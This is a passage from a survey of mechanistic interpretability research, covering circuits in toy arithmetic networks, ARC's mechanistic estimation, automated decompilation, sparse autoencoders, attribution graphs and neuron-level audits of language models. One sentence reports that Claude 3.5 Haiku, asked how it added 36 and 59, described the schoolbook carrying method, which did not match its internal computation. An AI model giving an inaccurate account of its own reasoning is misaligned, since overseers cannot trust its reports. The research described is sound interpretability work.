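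### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to the network's table of vectors. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible, and later parts of the network used five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores use almost entirely ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. If the proposed algorithm is right, the activation along each direction should follow cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) as a and b change. These formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation along each direction. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

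The ablations gave equally clear evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy didn't change.

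These results are easier to trust than most ablations in large models, since a one-layer network has no later layers to compensate for the ablation. But the formula doesn't describe the network perfectly, since it performs slightly better than the network, as Giles and colleagues' automata did.

Knowing the algorithm also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. The circular algorithm had begun to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before accuracy on new pairs improved. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, when training was removing the memorised answers. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that the change inside the network was gradual.

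### What a probe would find

If a researcher had instead trained a linear probe on the activations of this network's neurons, the probe would have predicted the answer almost perfectly, but she would have learned very little from that. The network itself computes its answer from those activations with a single set of weights, which amounts to a linear classifier. A probe would do just as well on a network of the same design that had memorised all 12,769 answers.

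She would learn much more from a probe trained to predict cos(2π × 14(a + b)/113), which would succeed because one of the ten directions follows this wave closely. But hardly anyone would think to use that label without first finding the frequencies in the weights. If she found all ten directions and removed them, the network would fail, which would show that it uses them. She still wouldn't know how the network gets from a and b to a + b, and networks can do this in more than one way.

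### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other gave every position the same fixed attention weight, so its attention could not help multiply activations. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which the researchers call the Clock.

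The other network used an algorithm they call the Pizza. It takes the average of the points for a and b, which is the midpoint between them inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network finds the answer by determining which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in. This requires absolute values rather than multiplication, and neurons of this type can easily compute absolute values.

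The two algorithms give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 1 modulo 7. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. The score for 2 + 6 is lower because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

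Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they reduced its vectors to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles partly compensate for one another's weaknesses. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

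They then varied attention strength and network width, and found that networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Some networks used several imperfect Pizzas at once, and others used more complicated methods without circles. So finding circles in a network's vectors, with a probe or a Fourier transform, doesn't show that the network uses the Clock. Nanda and colleagues had stronger evidence than circles alone, but their result applies to networks like theirs, not to modular addition in general.

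### Two accounts of the same network

Networks that combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects, are a more awkward case. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group. The numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

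1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations made of sines and cosines, and the algorithm becomes the one Nanda and colleagues found. In a network trained on the rearrangements of five cards, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only that part cut the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also found the matrices in the network's weights and activations.

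Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up exactly but came to a different conclusion. They found that the neurons check where individual cards end up rather than multiplying matrices. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the fifth card to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to the top. Together they bring the fifth card to the top only if m = n. One kind of neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of n, assigns the opposite numbers to those of m, and adds the two. The total is zero exactly when m = n. Because the neuron turns negative totals into zero, it takes further neurons to catch all the mismatches. With five cards and five places there are 25 such checks, which are enough to identify any rearrangement.

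Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The number of cards that two rearrangements put in the same place is the trace of a 5 × 5 matrix, and it is always one more than the trace given by the main representation that Chughtai and colleagues found. A network that checked each card and added up the matches would therefore produce nearly the scores they predicted, and one could also read their matrices from its activations. The accounts differ in how the neurons combine their inputs. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values before the nonlinear function acts. Their account predicts this, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. Their account is therefore more specific about the mechanism, while the matrices remain a good description of the scores.

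*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests a similar way to reconcile other results, arguing that one abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions that networks find for modular addition. If so, researchers who described different circuits may have been describing different versions of the same procedure. The details still matter, because the Clock and the Pizza have different weaknesses. Two teams can agree about the abstract algorithm and disagree about what the neurons do, so a claim to have "recovered the algorithm" should specify which level it describes.

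A network's algorithm can also look unreadable because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained to multiply modulo 113 use a few frequencies to add exponents. This works because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of the same fixed number, modulo 113, and powers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1. The networks had seemed to use every frequency at once, a much messier method than the one for addition, because researchers had used a Fourier transform suited to adding the numbers themselves. Arranging the numbers by exponent revealed the few frequencies. This is a small example of the problem of interpretable bases that Olah described.

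### Proofs and estimates as tests of an explanation

If an explanation accounts for 95% of the variation in a network's scores, the other 5% could still determine some of the answers. Researchers have proposed two stricter tests.

The first uses compact proofs, a method introduced by Gross and colleagues in 2024. The method judges an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. Running the modular addition network on all 12,769 pairs proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding. Someone who knew the algorithm could try to prove from the weights, with less calculation, that the correct answer nearly always gets the highest score. The proof would have to allow for the worst effect the unexplained 5% could have. A proof based on a false or vague explanation would guarantee only a low accuracy, and one based on a list of cases would require just as much calculation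 as running the network on every pair.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that does theoretical research on AI safety, asks for an accurate estimate instead of a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* compares two ways of finding a network's average output μ. One is to run the network on N random inputs and take the mean, which gives an expected squared error of

Var(output) / N

The other is a mechanistic estimate, in which μ is deduced from the network's structure. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets a mechanistic estimate do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the estimate has to do well on average over many related questions.

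For example, if a network is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs will typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that used as much computation would have to be at least that close.

A mechanistic estimate must also be reached by deduction. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, but there is a simple argument that its average output is 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be barely above 0, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. ARC is interested in such estimates because sampling is impractical for very rare events. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one, but someone who knew the structure could multiply the three probabilities.

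Proofs and estimates don't have to be readable. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be as long as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use these explanations to produce the estimates. That would give some of the benefits people want from reverse engineering, such as predictions about untested inputs.

### Models with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's test is difficult to pass even with tiny models. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. These ones have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

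| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two possible answers' scores is linear within each of six regions. ARC used the signs and sizes of a few weights to work out where the network must go wrong, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

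ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how unlikely the results of all the checks were and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given those results. The network is fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that went into training it. For the smallest network the total was about 40 bits, which ARC thought was plausibly low enough. Checking every region would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the network with 32 weights, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and did about as well as sampling.

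The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, and ARC could say what five of them do. One roughly keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another records how much the latest number raises that maximum. Other neurons hold the maximum with a different number left out, which helps with the task because the second-largest number is the maximum once the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needed 22 neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many connections to separate. ARC could not use what it knew to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

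We know what several components do and have a plausible algorithm that works, which would count as considerable progress by the standards of most interpretability research. But the trained network may not use that algorithm. This result is a reason for caution about partial explanations of much larger models. Those explanations may still be useful, since a person may want to know something much easier to work out than a network's exact accuracy.

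ARC has since beaten sampling on larger networks, but only on untrained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The method tracks the approximate distribution of activations from one layer to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Training can create patterns that these approximations leave out, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder.

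### Turning networks into code automatically

Each of these analyses took people a lot of work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the process with a system called MIPS, which turns a recurrent network into a Python program. It follows the same basic plan as Giles and colleagues' method for extracting automata:

1. Find the smallest network that performs the task with 100% accuracy.
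2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that leaves its behaviour the same.
3. Group its activations into clusters and work out which bits or whole numbers they stand for. For example, activations of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 fit the formula 1.5n + 0.2 with n = 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that describe how these numbers change at each step, and write them as code.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. In a network that adds binary numbers, MIPS found four clusters representing the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The program it wrote adds and carries the way children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues then used a software verification tool to prove that the program works for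 binary numbers of any length.

MIPS worked on a narrow range of tasks. It could extract a program for adding a list of numbers modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It also failed on tasks that required finding the most common number in a list, because the network stored its running totals as continuous quantities instead of distinct states. Michaud and colleagues tested it only on the 62 tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, and discarded the others.

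Correct code can also be hard to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without the simplification step wrote a program full of lines like "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". With that step, it wrote a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up. Both programs do the same thing, but only the second would help someone understand the network.

Two teams have since extended the approach to transformers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose internal values become discrete during training, which makes programs easier to extract. Their method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks they shared and could also handle some continuous quantities. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated ordinary small transformers into RASP, a programming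 language whose operations correspond to what a transformer does, such as selecting earlier positions and combining the information there.

Huang and colleagues first translate the whole network into a program. The translation is exact as long as a simpler linear step can replace a rescaling step in the network, but the program can be very long. They then use interventions to find parts of the program they can delete or replace with simpler ones. For a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The shortened program counts how often each letter occurs and picks the letter with the highest count.

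They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They had trained the networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, to see whether what they had learned would carry over to longer inputs:

| Type of task | Network worked on longer strings | Decompiled | Network failed on longer strings | Decompiled |
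|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as matching brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This supports part of the argument that reverse engineering helps predict behaviour on new inputs. All 17 networks that had a short program also worked on strings longer than any in their training. It is less certain that every network that works on longer strings has a short program, because the search found none for five of them. Huang and colleagues argue that the networks that failed on longer strings probably have no short program. That may be right, but a failed search can't prove it. A program also needs only 90% agreement with its network to count as a success, so some may still differ from their networks on a fair number of inputs.

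Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because it learns from such varied text, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it, as induction heads do in real language models.

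## Partial reverse engineering of language models

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, almost 90,000 times as many as the largest network in AlgZoo. It is tiny by current standards, but nobody has decompiled it. Researchers who reverse-engineer language models therefore try to explain one behaviour or one kind of component. They often report how much they have explained as a percentage, and it is worth checking what each figure is a percentage of.

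### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference between the two scores was 3.56.

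Using a form of activation patching, they worked backwards from the output and found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that seemed to matter. The heads carry out a short procedure:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that this name has appeared before.
2. Other heads copy that record to the last word, "to", where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
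3. Those later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" instead and raise its score.

Two of the 26 heads lower the score of "Mary", whereas the name movers raise it. Another eight have little effect until researchers ablate the name movers, and then they raise the score in the name movers' place, which is an example of self-repair.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences with different names. The difference between the two scores fell only to about 3.1, or 87% of its original value. This comparison measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces what the whole model does. Removing certain sets of heads did different amounts of damage to the circuit and the full model, so the circuit was incomplete. The researchers left the MLPs in place throughout and did not explain them.

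The 87% is an average, so it can hide large differences between sentences. A circuit that scored 6.2 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest would also average 3.1. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such scores also depend on seemingly minor choices in how the circuit is tested, such as whether researchers ablate whole heads or the connections between them.

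In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which both names appear twice. The three steps give no reason to prefer either name in these sentences, but the model still did well, using nearly the same heads. The original researchers had found the right heads, but their description of what the heads do was too simple to predict the model's behaviour on a slightly different sentence.

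### How a sparse autoencoder works

An attention head is also a large unit that may perform several functions. Researchers wanted smaller units, but they could not expect single neurons to work if superposition is real. They therefore used sparse autoencoders to look for the overlapping directions that superposition predicts.

An SAE takes an activation vector h and computes a list f, with one entry for each feature in its dictionary. It then uses the list to rebuild the activation:

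f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature. The dictionary usually has many more features than h has entries. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants b and c to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest entries of f.

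Suppose h has two entries, and the dictionary has three directions spaced evenly round a circle: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Both 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ reconstruct the activation (2, 0) perfectly, but the penalty favours 2d₁ because its coefficients add up to 2 rather than 5. An SAE can therefore pick out three features in a space with room for only two at right angles.

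The penalty also introduces an error. With λ = 0.4, the SAE minimizes its loss by setting the first entry to 1.8 instead of 2, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. In real models, the dictionary also misses some features altogether.

An SAE can leave out what matters most for a particular output, so researchers insert its reconstruction into the model and see how much worse the model predicts text. They have often reported the result as

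loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the SAE and 10 with zeros. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, which sounds excellent. But zeroing a whole layer's activations ruins a model, so almost anything looks good by comparison.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, preferred to measure the damage by how much compute it would have taken to train a model that predicts equally badly. By a rough rule from Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. The rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 is therefore equivalent to training with about a fortieth of the compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained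 with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original compute. Tracing a circuit means inserting SAEs at several layers, which can make this worse. Gao largely agreed with the criticism, while Nanda thought the conversion into compute was hard to do reliably.

An SAE can give readable features despite these errors. Researchers have found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for very specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The errors matter when someone says that a set of features explains the model, because the features leave out part of the computation.

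### Attribution graphs

An SAE lists features at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how some features produce others. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those connections for a whole prompt. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It represents the residual stream at each layer with a few features and learns to predict from them what the MLPs at that layer and all later ones will add, so the features can stand in for the MLPs.

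The model with transcoders in place of MLPs is called the replacement model. The best version for one 18-layer model picked the same next word as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore added uninterpreted "error" terms to make up for what the transcoders got wrong, and held the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

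With those values fixed, features affect one another linearly, so the influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is simply

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is how active s is and w(s → t) is the total strength of the routes from s to t. An attribution graph shows the features, error terms and input words as points, with these influences as arrows between them. The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers keep only the points and arrows that contribute most to the output and group similar features by hand.

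Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that favour naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

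This is good evidence that the model works out the state as a step toward the capital. The experiment reaches the second rung of the ladder, and the graph provides part of the account needed for the third. However, someone who had guessed the two-step procedure and tested only that would have missed the direct route.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were mostly short and chosen with a question in mind, so the estimate doesn't apply to the text people normally give a model. They added that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

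The graphs also leave out how attention works. In our agreement example, a graph could show that information about "dogs" reaches "gate", but not why the head attended to "dogs", because the researchers fixed the head's attention in advance. The indirect-object circuit, by contrast, explains where heads attend but leaves out the MLPs. Each graph also covers only one prompt, much as tracing a program on one input shows which lines ran but not what the other lines do.

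### Arithmetic by many rough rules

Arithmetic seems a promising place to look for a compact program inside a language model, because people know several short programs for doing it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for one in four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. They first used activation patching to find the parts of each model that mattered for arithmetic, then examined individual MLP neurons in the later layers.

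The arithmetic neurons the researchers found follow rough rules. One might respond when the answer falls in a certain range, another when one of the two numbers is even, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 150 to 159 and another those of answers ending in 8, so 158 is the only answer that both raise. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a sum, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. In one model with saved versions from training, this combination of rules was already the main source of correct answers early on.

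Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum roughly, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match what the researchers saw in its activations.

A combination like this still counts as an algorithm, as the three agreement rules did. But decompiling the modular addition network was so valuable because one formula covered all 12,769 pairs. Here, a rule about answers in the 150s applies only to those answers, so someone who had explained most of the neurons could still be wrong about the sums that depend on the rest.

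The rules may also be parts of a simpler mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied some of the same models, including GPT-J. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several sizes, and argued that the models add with a version of the Clock. A neuron that reads a circle of circumference 10 would appear to follow a rule about last digits. The two accounts may therefore describe the same neurons at different levels, as happened with the networks that combine permutations. The helix account doesn't explain everything the models do either.

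### Transformers trained to have few connections

If ordinary models are hard to decompile, developers could train models that are easier. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the most extreme models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one idea over many neurons.

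The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they replaced the value of each remaining part with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. A person can follow every step, including how the head finds the opening mark, which an attribution graph would leave out.

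In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets across the text before it. The researchers predicted that a lot of extra text would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong, which it did. Reverse engineers hope to use a model's algorithm to predict failures they have not seen, and this is a small example.

The sparse models are easier to read, but they need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, which rules out training a leading model this way. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could read the first to understand the second, but these results were preliminary. The circuits show that a transformer can do simple tasks in a readable way, but they don't show whether ordinary transformers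 do.

### The case against superposition

Cammarata thinks they largely do. He was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In* and had long accepted superposition, but his October 2026 essay on "already clean" networks reverses that view. He now argues that the *Zoom In* researchers misread their own examples.

The best-known example was the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. The other example was the car detector whose signal seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. If the network had stored "car" there as a hidden direction, some later neuron should read that combination, but he says none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

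Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on the network's design and weak tools. When he trained a version with newer design improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. This is evidence against the idea that superposition is a response to a shortage of neurons.

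This seriously weakens the evidence from vision models. Its implications for language models, which have to deal with far more concepts, are less clear. The original InceptionV1 design also had messy deep layers when he retrained it, although he found that their neurons expanded to respond to related concepts rather than arbitrary mixtures.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several things for other reasons, for example because the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. The same distinction limits conclusions from readable neurons, since most neurons in a model could have a clear meaning while some features existed only as combinations of neurons.

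### What 90% of neurons means

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. Its neurons are slightly more complicated than those in the original transformer. Each one computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the vector it reads, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Because a can be positive or negative, one neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions, and the inputs that produce each sign may differ. He therefore counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

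These numbers differ greatly from earlier ones. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers scored the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Some of the change may come from better tools and different models, and some from what researchers count as a single function.

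Much of the disagreement is about weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata calls this "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing this history makes the neuron easy to understand. But someone who could explain almost any pair of meanings after the fact would find very few arbitrary mixtures, so such explanations need a test they could fail. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide that depends on the chosen thresholds.

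### Switching off weak neurons and testing descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this kind of model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

In the first experiment, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for every token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The model therefore relies mainly on a small share of its neurons for any one token, but that share differs from token to token, so 92.2% of the neurons couldn't simply be removed. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a 2.9% rise in loss is roughly equivalent to training with a little over half the computing. That reduction is modest compared with the early SAEs, but not negligible.

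Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Grouping by connections improves on judging whether the inputs look alike to a person, since two dissimilar inputs may serve the same purpose in the model.

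They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron in English, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- **Simulation.** The model predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Putting these predictions back in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, when the neuron was strongly active.
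- **Writing new text.** From the descriptions, researchers could get text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is impressive because a description that only summarised known examples probably wouldn't achieve it. The 95% is easier to achieve. Almost all random passages are unrelated to Colorado, so even a vague description would exclude them. Passages about Utah or mountains would be a harder test. The 73% applies only to strong activations, and the researchers found that descriptions were less precise for weaker ones. They defend this limit by arguing that the model depends most on the strong activations.

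### What neurons add, and the Jacobian lens

A neuron's meaning can seem unclear if one considers only what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's output. In their example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the man credited with writing the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention the name.

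*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains that a neuron always adds its activation times the same vector w, so its effect resembles that of a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts. It is difficult to work out what w means. Multiplying w directly by the final weights that turn activations into word scores is one option, but this ignores everything the later layers do to it.

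They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a simple account of it. One nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ and records how the final layer moves in response. For a small nudge, the response is described by a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many positions and prompts gives

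J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

and the scores for a neuron's vector are

scores = W_U J_ℓ w

where W_U holds the final weights, with one row for each word. Suppose that adding 0.1w raises the score of "John" by 0.5 in one sentence and by 0.3 in another. The rates are 5 and 3, so the average is 4. If "John" and its variants have the highest averages, the lens reads the neuron as adding "John".

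Using this lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Both results make neurons much more convenient units for tracing a circuit than people had thought.

The lens's average Jacobian may be wrong for a particular sentence, because later layers respond differently in different contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and gives little weight to the noisy ones. The lens also translates everything into words. This works very well for a neuron that adds "John", but there may be no word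 for what a neuron adds when it marks a noun as the subject or keeps track of brackets.

### Objections to the new evidence

Neel Nanda, whose team turned away from ambitious reverse engineering in 2025, thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Nanda finds the work interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes the underlying problems no easier. Calling it a hunch was fairer in October than it is now, because the experiments by Tigges and colleagues appeared in November.

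Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This is compatible with an estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main function, because knowing what individual neurons do is different from understanding how the whole network behaves. In ARC's network of 432 weights, for example, researchers could say what five of the 16 neurons did, but they could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

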